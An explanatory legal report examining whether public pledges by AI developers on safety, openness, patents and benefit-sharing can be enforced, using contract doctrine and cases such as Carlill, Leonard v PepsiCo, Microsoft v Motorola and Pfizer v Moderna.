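# Are public pledges by AI developers legally enforceable?

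## What AI developers have promised, and what it means to enforce a promise

Companies that build advanced AI systems make many public promises, for example to test new models for dangerous abilities, to hold back a model they cannot make safe, to publish models so that anyone can run them, or to share the proceeds if the technology makes them enormously rich. A pledge is a public statement of what a company will or will not do, made without a signed agreement with the people who stand to benefit.

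Most AI pledges are not contracts, so a company that drops one will usually not face a claim for breach of contract. But a pledge can still have legal effects, even though the company made it voluntarily. A court may refuse to let the company sue people who relied on its pledge. A regulator may treat a broken pledge as a deceptive statement. Legislators may turn the practice into a duty, and to some extent they already have. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the safety policies developers first wrote for themselves became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

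A pledge can also matter in a lawsuit about something other than the pledge itself. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, concedes that companies can abandon these commitments whenever they like with few immediate consequences, as Google did in early 2025 with its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. But if an AI system injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the developer was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Courts often look at what comparable companies do, so a precaution that much of the industry has publicly adopted can become the standard for judging the developer. Wildeford's argument implies that this could count even against a developer that never signed anything. The plaintiff would still be suing over the injury, however, and would recover nothing for the broken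 promise itself.

In this report, a pledge is "binding" if at least one person or authority can enforce it in court. The same pledge may bind a company toward its customers but not toward the public.

### Safety, openness and a share of the gains

AI pledges fall roughly into three kinds. Safety pledges are the best documented. Earlier rounds included the commitments that the White House announced in 2023. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in early 2025. The strongest commitment concerns models whose risks a company cannot bring below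 its own thresholds. In that case, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Much of the surrounding text weakens that promise. The companies choose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Their approaches "may evolve", so long as they explain the change in public. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company could use this provision to abandon the "not at all" promise. The question has practical importance because Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would "obviously"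 have to accompany them.

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading AI developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements from the next summit, in Seoul, "speak for themselves".

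Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the more recent Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. In a passage that applies only to developers, they commit to put in place mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the passage in full. The commitment is fairly plain, although it has no deadline.

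Their promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that had never let outsiders evaluate its models could argue that it was keeping this promise. Elsewhere the developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from models, or "recognize" the importance of internal governance, and it is hard to see how a developer could breach either statement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

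Openness pledges are promises to release models or research, and they tend to be shorter and more casual. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of its Grok 2.5 model, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. Musk added on X that Grok 3 would become open source "in about 6 months", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. When the six months were nearly up, a user asked about it and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. The model was apparently still unreleased about a year after the original post, though the evidence is thin, since 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarizes a Reddit thread.

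Benefit-sharing pledges concern money. In March 2019 OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, announced a new company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The two pledges have little in common legally. OpenAI built its cap into the terms on which people invested, so signed documents backed the announcement. The Anthropic founders pledged their own money, which does not oblige the company to do anything.

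### Four questions to ask of any pledge

A promise is a statement that commits the speaker to act, or not to act, in a way the listener may fairly count on. A forecast makes no such commitment, and Musk's "in about 6 months" could be read as either. The wording of a pledge can also be uncertain. The version of the Paris Call in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The versions from the Dutch government and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The Dutch list of signers, from a day later, has nine governments and nine companies but omits Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. One extra word in an introductory paragraph probably makes no legal difference, but anyone who wanted to sue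 on the Paris Call would first have to establish which text a given company had agreed to.

It also matters to whom the company made the promise. Musk was addressing everyone on X. The Seoul companies made their commitments to no one in particular, although two governments announced them. In Paris, governments signed the same document as the companies, so a court could at least consider them as possible recipients of the promise. But the Dutch government classifies the text as a "diplomatic statement", which is an unlikely label for a bargain.

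Standing is the legal term for a particular person's right to bring a particular claim. Federal courts in the United States require the person suing to have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A general worry about reckless AI development, shared with millions of others, is not normally enough. However, a statute can give a public authority the power to sue without any injury of its own.

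A remedy is what a court grants the winning party. Damages are money for the person who suffered the loss. A civil penalty is also money, but it generally goes to the state. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. Sometimes a pledge gives people only a defense, which they can use to defeat a lawsuit brought by the company.

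A pledge can do well on one of these questions and fail on another. The promise made in Paris to build shutdown mechanisms is clear enough for a judge to understand, but a citizen who read about it in a newspaper would have great difficulty showing standing to sue.

### Keeping a promise, paying for reliance, punishing a falsehood

People who say a pledge "should be enforceable" may mean any of three results, and the law treats them separately. Suppose a small software firm read Musk's post, hired two engineers and rented servers to build a product on Grok 3, then ran out of money waiting.

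If the firm wants the model, it is asking a court to enforce xAI's promise, either by ordering the release or by awarding what the firm would have earned if xAI had released it. Courts do this for contracts, though they much prefer awarding money to ordering a party to perform.

Or the firm might recover only its wasted salaries and server bills. These are reliance damages, which compensate the firm for what it spent because of what Musk had said. One practice guide's chapter on *Promissory Estoppel* describes them as the sum that puts the plaintiff where it would have been had it not relied on the promise, and they never include lost profits. The line between this result and the previous one is not sharp, because the same chapter says a court may sometimes enforce the promise itself. *The Waning of Promissory Estoppel* records a long disagreement among scholars about which of the two measures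 courts use, and which they should use.

The last possibility is that a regulator might argue the post was false or misleading because xAI had no plan to release Grok 3 when Musk said it would. The aim would not be to compensate the firm. If the regulator won, xAI might pay a penalty, but Grok 3 could stay closed. The argument might also fail against a company that meant its pledge and changed its mind a year later, because that company broke a promise but may not have said anything untrue.

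### The patent precedent and where it runs out

Courts have said very little about AI pledges. The closest equivalent with a substantial legal literature is the patent pledge, a public promise by a patent holder to limit how it uses its patents. In 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 patents against open-source software. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, announced that the company would not sue "anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology". *Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) catalogued more than 150 such promises made outside the formal bodies that set technical standards. Patent pledges, like AI pledges, are awkward for lawyers because a company makes them voluntarily, to the public at large, and without receiving payment or other consideration (something given in exchange for a promise).

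The wording of these patent pledges varies as widely as that of AI pledges. *Playing Nice with Patents* (Maracke and Metzger, 2016) contrasts a pledge by thirty-three companies, mostly start-ups, whose text says it is "not legally binding", with the Eco-Patent Commons, whose members "irrevocably" promised not to assert listed patents against environmentally useful products. No court had tested such a voluntary pledge when the paper was written. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge* (Lenarczyk and Aboy, 2025), the first judicial analysis came from the High Court in London, in a dispute over Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic.

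Contreras proposes that courts should enforce only the pledges that are likely to make others rely on them. This is an argument about what the law should be, but it is useful to apply it to AI. The case for enforcing openness pledges would be strong, because firms plan products around models they expect to get. It would be weak for a promise to hold back a dangerous model, since most of the people it protects have never heard of the promise and do not invest or build anything in reliance on it.

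A bigger difference is that a patent holder can't break its pledge without going to court. Suppose a rival carmaker copies a Tesla charging design. Nothing happens to the rival unless Tesla sues. If Tesla does sue, the rival is the defendant, so it doesn't need standing or proof of loss. It asks the judge only to reject Tesla's claim because of Tesla's 2014 pledge.

An AI developer can train a model beyond a threshold at which it had promised to stop without involving a court, and perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing. To enforce the pledge, someone has to discover the breach, show standing, find a legal rule that makes the promise enforceable, prove that the company crossed a threshold it drew up itself, and ask for an order that a court could realistically supervise. Lawyers often contrast promises not to sue with promises to act. The contrast is right in substance, but its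 wording can mislead, because the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" is also a promise to refrain from something and is no easier to enforce for that.

One AI pledge, OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively, falls squarely within the patent precedent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates it to 11 October 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) limits the pledge to parties that do not bring or threaten a claim against the company, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". A developer whom OpenAI sued could raise the pledge as a defense, with all the procedural advantages of Tesla's hypothetical rival, but would have to persuade the judge that competing with OpenAI does not count as harming it. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues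 that the exceptions are so broad that the statement is "less of a promise than it seems". Lenarczyk and Aboy also see a problem in the pledge's lack of a stated duration.

How someone can enforce an openness pledge depends on whether the company has released the model. Once it has released the model under a license, a user it sues for copying can raise the license as a defense, within the license's limits (xAI's license for Grok 2.5 restricts commercial derivatives). Before the release, the company has only promised to act, so a firm waiting for xAI to release Grok 3 under a license would have to bring the claim itself.

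## When a public statement becomes a contract

A firm waiting for xAI to release Grok 3 would be strongest with a contract claim, but it would have to show that Musk's post promised the release in exchange for something. English and American courts have long accepted that a company can make a contract with a stranger who read its advertisement, even without a signed document. In this kind of contract, called a unilateral contract, the company promises something in return for an act, and the stranger accepts by doing the act, without promising anything.

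American judges often take the rules from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but it is very influential. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reproduces many of its sections. Under section 24, a statement is an offer if it shows willingness to make a bargain and a listener could fairly think that saying yes would conclude it. Under section 53, people can accept an offer by performing an act only if the offer invites them to. Section 17 requires consideration, which means the company must want something in exchange for its promise and the other side must give it in exchange for that promise. Under section 33, the terms must be certain enough for a court to recognize a breach and choose a remedy.

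Under section 21, a company's promise can form a contract even if the company did not intend to be legally bound, but a clear sign that the promise should have no legal effect may prevent this.

Musk's post fails as a contract mainly because he asked for nothing in return. Suppose he had written that anyone who reported fifty genuine bugs in Grok 2.5 would receive the Grok 3 weights in February. A programmer who reported fifty would have a respectable claim. If Musk tried to withdraw the offer when she had reported only thirty, section 45 would protect her. According to H2O's *Restatement (2d) 25, 45 and 87*, an offer of this type becomes an option contract once someone begins the requested act, so the company can no longer revoke it. She would still have to report the other twenty bugs before xAI owed her anything.

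### The smoke ball and the fighter jet

The leading case on promises to the public is the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892). During an influenza epidemic in the early 1890s, the company sold a ball that puffed powdered carbolic acid into the user's nostrils. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used the ball three times a day for two weeks and still caught influenza, and added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the £100. The company's lawyers made most of the arguments that an AI developer might make today against enforcing a pledge, and the court rejected all of them.

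The company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff", sales talk that nobody takes literally. Lord Justice Lindley answered that the company had mentioned the bank deposit to rule that out. The company also argued that nobody can contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen replied that it had made an offer to the whole world, but a contract only with the people who came forward and did what it asked. Mrs Carlill also didn't need to tell the company she was accepting. Bowen compared the offer to a reward for a lost dog, where the owner doesn't expect people to write to him before they start looking.

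The lawyers also argued that the company had received nothing for its promise, and that using the ball was only a condition of the reward, just as a parent might promise a child a present if she comes downstairs to fetch it. The judges disagreed because the advertisement amounted to a request to use the ball. Mrs Carlill's two weeks of inconvenience were enough consideration, and the company also gained because seeing people use the ball would lead others to buy it. An AI company may similarly gain public trust by publishing a safety pledge. But the smoke ball company gained from an act it had requested, whereas AI companies usually don't ask anyone to do anything in their safety pledges.

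The advertisement in Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co set no time limit for catching influenza. Lord Justice Lindley preferred a reasonable time after the treatment, which a chemist and a physician could help a court estimate. Lord Justice Bowen thought the protection lasted only while the customer kept using the smoke ball. Lord Justice A. L. Smith did not choose, because Mrs Carlill would win either way. A promise can therefore be enforceable even if its wording leaves a gap. If a developer had contracted to test its "dangerous" models, people could argue about which models were dangerous, but a court could still find a breach if the developer had tested none of its models.

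A little over a century later, an American court refused to enforce an advertisement that at first seemed just as specific. In a PepsiCo television commercial, a teenager showed off a T-shirt priced at 75 "Pepsi Points" and a leather jacket priced at 1,450, then landed outside his school in a Harrier fighter jet priced at 7,000,000. Customers could buy points for ten cents each. In March 1996, John Leonard sent in fifteen original points and a check for $700,008.50 to order the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo's agents returned the check.

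Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo in 1999 without a trial. Her opinion, reprinted in *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024), is famous for explaining why the commercial is funny. She observed, for example, that no school would provide landing space for a student's fighter jet. But she had already decided the case on the ground that the commercial was not an offer. An advertisement normally invites customers to make an offer, which the seller can accept or refuse. The commercial referred viewers to a catalog for the details, and the catalog's order form listed fifty-three items, none of them a jet. Leonard had therefore made the offer, and PepsiCo had turned it down. Wood added that New York law required a signed writing for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, and Leonard had none. The federal appeals court affirmed for substantially the same reasons, according to FindLaw's copy of the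 ruling.

The joke and the bank deposit both help explain why the two cases came out differently. For AI pledges, it matters more that the smoke ball company told readers exactly what to do and what they would then receive, leaving itself nothing further to decide. Safety pledges are rarely jokes, so AI companies could seldom rely on Wood's reasoning about humor, but they could almost always rely on the rule about offers.

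An advertisement can still be an offer if it is clear and leaves nothing to negotiate. Wood cited a Minneapolis store that had advertised fur coats at $1 each, first come, first served. Wood also cited a promise made at a hearing, which is closer to the setting in which AI executives speak. The vice-president of a firm that distributed punchboards, a gambling game, told the Washington State Gambling Commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one. A former bartender found two, and a court awarded him the money. An executive who tells a legislative committee that the company will never release an unsafe model may be equally serious, but has not asked anyone to do anything.

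Leonard also wanted to find out what PepsiCo's staff had thought of the commercial. Judge Wood refused to allow this, because the test is how a reasonable person would understand the words. An AI company therefore couldn't avoid a contract by proving that it had privately regarded its pledge as public relations, and an employee's sincere belief that the pledge was binding wouldn't help someone trying to enforce it.

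### Why courts enforce promises to standards bodies

American courts have enforced one kind of public commitment by technology companies as a contract, the promise to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Products such as phones and games consoles work together because engineers agree on technical standards, which often include patented inventions. Once every manufacturer has adopted a standard, the owner of a patent essential to it could demand far more than the invention is worth, so many standards bodies ask patent owners for a FRAND commitment. American courts often call this RAND.

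The main example is *Microsoft v. Motorola*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2015. The opinion, available from WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), describes the policy of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets standards for video coding among other things. Under this policy, a patent holder declares that it will negotiate licenses with everyone on reasonable terms. If it is unwilling, the ITU leaves anything that depends on the patent out of the standard. The patent holder thus accepts limits on what it can charge, and in return the ITU includes the technology in a standard used in products all over the world.

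Microsoft was not a party to Motorola's declarations. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, but an outsider whom they meant to benefit, called a third-party beneficiary, can too. The trial judge, James Robart, held that Motorola had made enforceable contracts with the ITU and with the body responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, and that Microsoft could enforce both because it used the standards. Motorola appealed, but the existence of a contract was not among the four issues the Ninth Circuit listed to decide. The case is therefore stronger authority on what a FRAND commitment requires than on whether it is a contract.

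The dispute began in October 2010, when Motorola sent Microsoft two letters offering licenses for its Wi-Fi and video patents at 2.25% of the price of each finished product, including every computer that ran Windows. For a $200 console, that would be $4.50 for each group of patents. Robart later concluded that a reasonable rate for the video patents was about half a cent per unit, and no more than about 16 cents. Before that ruling, Motorola had also asked a German court to stop Microsoft from selling products that used the video standard. In response, Microsoft moved its European distribution center from Germany to the Netherlands.

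In 2013 a jury found that Motorola had broken its duty to act in good faith under the commitments, both in its general conduct and in seeking injunctions. It awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, including $11.49 million for the move and $3.03 million for lawyers' fees and litigation costs. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award and rejected Motorola's argument that the constitutional right to go to court protected its lawsuits. The judges held that this right does not excuse a company from a contractual promise not to sue.

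In Microsoft v. Motorola, Motorola had promised to license its patents on "reasonable" terms but had not specified a royalty rate. Judge Robart heard eighteen witnesses and wrote 207 pages to establish what the parties would have agreed to in a hypothetical negotiation. So courts will work hard to define a loose term. In this case, experts could compare prices because companies license patents every day. A judge deciding whether a company had released a model "responsibly" would have fewer comparisons to use.

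### A statement on a website

Contreras, who catalogued patent pledges, has warned against reading too much into the FRAND cases. In a 2013 interview with O'Connor for the website Patent Progress, he accepted that contract law may fit standards bodies whose members have signed agreements. But he said that a one-sided statement on a website has "none of the attributes" of a contract, such as offer, acceptance and consideration. He still believes that companies making such pledges intend to be bound by them, but he considers contract law a poor way to hold them to it.

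Most public pledges by AI developers are not contracts, but some could be. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company was held to a promise it had made only in a newspaper advertisement. Maracke and Metzger describe how a patent pledge could meet the American requirements for a contract. The company offers not to enforce its patents against those who observe certain conditions, a business accepts by using the patents, and its compliance with the conditions is the consideration. OpenAI's patent pledge could fit this pattern because it covers only those who refrain from bringing claims against the company. A business that used an OpenAI patent and gave up a lawsuit of its own in return would have provided consideration for the promise.

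Maracke and Metzger see consideration as the greatest obstacle to enforcing a pledge as a contract, because many pledges involve no exchange. The form of the pledge matters more than where the company publishes it. *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools* (Contreras, 2025) sorts pledges into unilateral covenants, bilateral commitments and public licenses before covering how anyone could enforce them. The chapter also discusses the litigation over Moderna's vaccine pledge.

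Most AI safety pledges are one-sided in this way. The two governments that hosted the Seoul commitments offered the companies nothing comparable to a place in a technical standard. The position would be different if, say, an industry body certified AI models only for developers that signed a promise to publish their test results for business customers. The developer would get the certificate in exchange for the promise, and a customer could argue, as Microsoft did, that the parties meant the promise to benefit it.

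### German law and publicly promised rewards

In Germany the plaintiff does not have to prove consideration. According to Maracke and Metzger, a German contract still requires an offer and an acceptance. The offer must show an intention to be bound, which courts judge by how a reasonable recipient would understand it. The acceptance need not reach the company if it would not customarily be sent or if the company has waived it. A firmly worded patent pledge could therefore become a contract with every business that uses the patents, unless the pledge is labeled "not legally binding." A company may also unexpectedly face a German court applying German law, because a clause choosing another country's law covers only the contractual side of a patent pledge.

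Two German doctrines can give some effect even to a statement that falls short of an offer, but only as a defense. Maracke and Metzger suggest that a public announcement like Tesla's may count as "simple consent" to the use of its patents. They take the idea from a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that people who had put pictures online without blocking search engines had consented to Google's image search showing small copies of them. Such consent prevents the owner from claiming damages for past use, but the owner can withdraw it for the future. A defendant might also argue that a company that promises not to sue and then sues is acting in bad faith, although Maracke and Metzger knew of no German case that had applied this argument to a broken patent pledge.

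A special rule in German law makes publicly promised rewards binding without acceptance or consideration. Under section 657 of the German Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 11. Promise of a reward*, anyone who publicly announces a reward for an act must pay the person who performs it, even if that person did not act for the reward. Common-law courts generally expect the claimant to have known about the offer, and Bowen spoke of people who perform "on the faith of the advertisement". However, the German rule is less generous to someone who has started the act but not finished it. Section 658 lets the promisor revoke the reward until someone has performed the act, unless the promisor has waived that right, while section 45 of the American Restatement gives some protection to a person who has begun the work.

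If an AI company offered $20,000 to anyone who found a way around its model's safeguards, a researcher in Germany who found one could claim the money under section 657, even without having heard of the offer. But the section covers only rewards, and a promise to stop training at some level of danger doesn't offer one. To enforce a pledge like that, a plaintiff would have to show an offer, an acceptance and an intention to be bound, as German law ordinarily requires.

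### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies commit to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. They also commit to protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other commitments are to share information about risks, prioritize research on societal harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

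A lawyer would have some evidence for arguing that this was a contract. The companies repeatedly "commit" to act, which is stronger than describing a policy. The administration was an identifiable other party, and the White House's fact sheet on the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, describes it as one that "secures" the commitments, as a negotiator might. The companies received a presidential endorsement, and the text links red-teaming to successful products and public confidence, a commercial benefit similar to the smoke ball company's extra sales. The public could then claim to be a third-party beneficiary, as Microsoft was.

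Calling a pledge "voluntary" would not settle whether it is a contract either, because people enter contracts voluntarily. In *Carlill*, the company's lawyers argued that it had made only a promise "in honour". Smith, a judge in the Court of Appeal, replied that he could understand this only as a promise without consideration.

The claim still fails because the companies made no offer. An offer leaves the other side something to agree to, but according to the introduction the companies were making the commitments "immediately", and there is no sign that these would lapse if the government, or anyone else, declined. Nothing in the text makes one company's commitment depend on another's either, so the lawyer would have no basis there for arguing instead that the seven companies exchanged promises with one another. Such an exchange would solve the problem of consideration, and a company that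 spent heavily on testing would have a reason to sue a rival that did none.

An act of acceptance is just as difficult to find. The smoke ball company asked people to use the ball, but the AI companies did not ask the public to buy a subscription, test a model or refrain from anything. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT because of the commitments would not have accepted an offer by subscribing, though they might have relied on the commitments, which may matter under promissory estoppel.

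The government did not promise to refrain from regulating, which would have been the most valuable consideration it could have given. In the same document, the White House announced that it would continue to take executive action and pursue legislation. Its endorsement was worth something to the companies, but the text does not present it as given in exchange for their commitments. The introduction also calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", which suggests that the binding obligations were still to come. A court could treat that as a sign that nobody meant these promises to have legal effect.

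Some of the terms are more definite than critics might expect. A company that published no report on a major new model would have broken its commitment on any sensible reading, and outside researchers have since scored the companies' compliance. The promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks is so loose that a company could hardly breach it. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful" than the frontier of the time, which the document illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others. The document gives no way to measure power. As with the missing time limit in *Carlill*, this might not matter much in practice, since today's leading models exceed GPT-4 by any measure.

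The end date is a bigger problem. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. A contract can end with an event instead of a date, but the text does not identify whose regulations count. A company could argue that laws in California, New York or the EU have already released it. A plaintiff would reply that the companies made these promises to the federal government, so they must have meant federal regulations. The word "intend" also helps the company, because someone can state an intention without promising to keep to it.

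The document also contains no enforcement terms. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's analysis from the same month, found no compliance mechanism and pointed instead to the law on deceptive practices as a possible means of enforcement. Courts can supply remedies for a contract without an enforcement clause, but a judge would struggle to put a figure on the government's loss if a company skipped some red-teaming.

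Members of the public would face another obstacle even if there were a contract. American courts distinguish between people whom a contract is meant to benefit and people who merely happen to benefit, and they are reluctant to let ordinary citizens sue over a company's promise to the government. Microsoft belonged to a defined group, the manufacturers that needed a license, and could show exactly what the breach had cost it. Most members of the public would not belong to such a group and could not show exactly what they had lost.

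The commitment to reward people who report flaws is the one most likely to lead to a contract, but only if a company sets up a program under it. Suppose one of the seven companies does so and advertises a $10,000 reward for a particular kind of flaw. A researcher who finds such a flaw and reports it according to the rules is in much the same position as Mrs Carlill, and can sue for the $10,000 unless the program's terms leave payment to the company's discretion.

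## Whether a pledge can be withdrawn: the Moderna vaccine patents

A company cannot normally escape a contract by announcing a change of mind. Most public pledges are not contracts, so it matters whether the company can withdraw them and what happens to people who have already acted as the pledge allowed. Courts in England and Germany have ruled on this in a dispute about COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna had publicly promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic. It then sued its competitors Pfizer and BioNTech while the World Health Organization (WHO) still classed COVID-19 as an international emergency. Mr Justice Richards gave the English ruling, *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc*, in the High Court on 2 July 2024.

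### Moderna's promise and its "update"

On 8 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had been approved in Europe or the United States, Moderna pledged in a press release that "while the pandemic continues" it would not sue other makers of COVID-19 vaccines for using its COVID-19 patents. It acknowledged that other vaccines in development might use its patented technology, and said it felt a special obligation to help end the pandemic. It also offered to license its technology for the period after the pandemic.

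A long paragraph on "forward-looking statements" followed. US-listed companies routinely add such a paragraph to their press releases because securities law protects them from some investor lawsuits over predictions if they label the predictions and attach warnings. Moderna's paragraph expressly covered its "stance" on enforcing its patents. In it, the company described the statements as "neither promises nor guarantees", warned readers not to place "undue reliance" on them, and said they reflected its expectations only on the day of publication.

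Before Moderna made its pledge, Pfizer and BioNTech had already decided in January 2020 to develop a vaccine together, and had agreed in July to supply the British government with 30 million doses if regulators approved it. They knew about the pledge from around the time it came out, but never told Moderna that they were relying on it.

On 7 March 2022, Moderna announced that it was "updating" the pledge. It said it would never enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said that supply was no longer a barrier in other countries, and that it expected companies using its technology there to respect its intellectual property. It was still willing to license the technology on commercially reasonable terms. Pfizer and BioNTech knew about this statement too and did not object at the time.

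Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in Massachusetts and Germany in August 2022 and in England the following month, and also sued in the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium. Klos (2025), a journalist at JUVE Patent, reports that Moderna wanted damages for sales after 8 March 2022. It did not try to take their vaccine, Comirnaty, off the market. In England a different judge found one of Moderna's two patents invalid but the other valid and infringed, so Pfizer and BioNTech needed the pledge as a defense. They argued that it had protected them until 5 May 2023, when the WHO's emergency committee advised that the emergency was over, which left fourteen months of sales in dispute.

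### What a reasonable reader would have understood

Moderna argued that its pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech because they insisted that they were using their own technology, so its patents could not have blocked them. Richards disagreed. It is often hard to know whether a product infringes a patent, so a manufacturer may honestly believe that its product doesn't and still want an assurance that the patent won't be enforced. Moderna had given that assurance to anyone making vaccines against the pandemic, and it did not exclude the companies it knew were already developing them.

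Richards also rejected Moderna's argument that the pandemic had ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it could use. A pandemic affects the whole world, so a reader would not expect it to end one country at a time. But Moderna hadn't mentioned the WHO's classification. Richards concluded that the pledge contained no clear test for when the pandemic would be over, even though a company producing vaccine every day would need to know exactly when it started to infringe. If he had to choose between the two dates, he preferred May 2023.

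Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the forward-looking-statements paragraph concerned only investors. Richards accepted that readers would recognize it as boilerplate, but he did not think a vaccine manufacturer would ignore it. He thought readers would understand from it that Moderna could change its mind even during the pandemic, and that Moderna's statement was not a promise even before any such change. Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this made the pledge pointless, since a manufacturer would hardly spend large sums on a vaccine if Moderna could start suing at any moment. Richards replied that the pledge was still useful because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree if they asked for a proper contract.

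This answer is not very satisfying, because Moderna presented the pledge as a way to end the pandemic as quickly as possible, and a manufacturer loses time if it has to negotiate a contract first. But a manufacturer that read "neither promises nor guarantees" and invested anyway could hardly claim it had not been warned.

The remaining question was what the March 2022 statement meant. Pfizer and BioNTech said it was too unclear to withdraw anything, because Moderna had called it an update and had never said that the pandemic was over. Richards thought the contrast between the 92 countries and the rest made it plain that Moderna had extended the pledge for poorer countries and withdrawn it for richer ones. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported it that way on the same day.

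### No offer, no acceptance

Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge had led to a unilateral contract, which Moderna could not revoke until the pandemic ended. Moderna has its central administration in Massachusetts, so Richards applied that state's contract law, with help from two expert witnesses. Pfizer and BioNTech called Chief Justice Ireland, who had presided over the state's highest court, and Moderna called Timothy Murray, author of the treatise *Corbin on Contracts*.

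Richards held that Moderna had made no offer. A company that makes a revocable offer still has obligations to anyone who accepts before it is revoked, but Moderna had told readers that it was not promising anything. The missing end date also supported this conclusion, since under section 33 of the *Restatement* an open term may suggest that no offer was intended.

He went on to ask whether Pfizer and BioNTech would have accepted an offer if there had been one. Ireland thought this was simple, because anyone who does the requested act while knowing about the offer has accepted it, whatever their motives. Ireland took an example from the *Restatement*, in which a man knows about a reward for information on a criminal but gives the information because he thinks he is dying, wants to ease his conscience and wants revenge on the criminal for a beating. The man can still claim the reward. Richards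 noticed that Ireland had left out the companion example, in which the man gets no reward because the police trick him into giving the information while he is trying to clear his own name.

Murray's account allowed for both examples. He relied on another treatise, *Williston on Contracts*, which discusses a person who finds and returns a lost watch. The finder may want the reward or may simply be honest, and the act alone doesn't show which. Someone who does the act knowing of the offer is therefore presumed to have accepted it, but the circumstances can rebut that presumption. Richards adopted this view and held that the circumstances rebutted the presumption here. Pfizer and BioNTech had been working on their vaccine and signing contracts to deliver it before Moderna said anything, and they would have made it anyway. For the same reasons, they had given no consideration.

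Mrs Carlill, by contrast, bought her smoke ball because of the advertisement. On Richards's reasoning, the same pledge may be worth more to a newcomer who starts work because of it than to an established competitor who was already doing the work.

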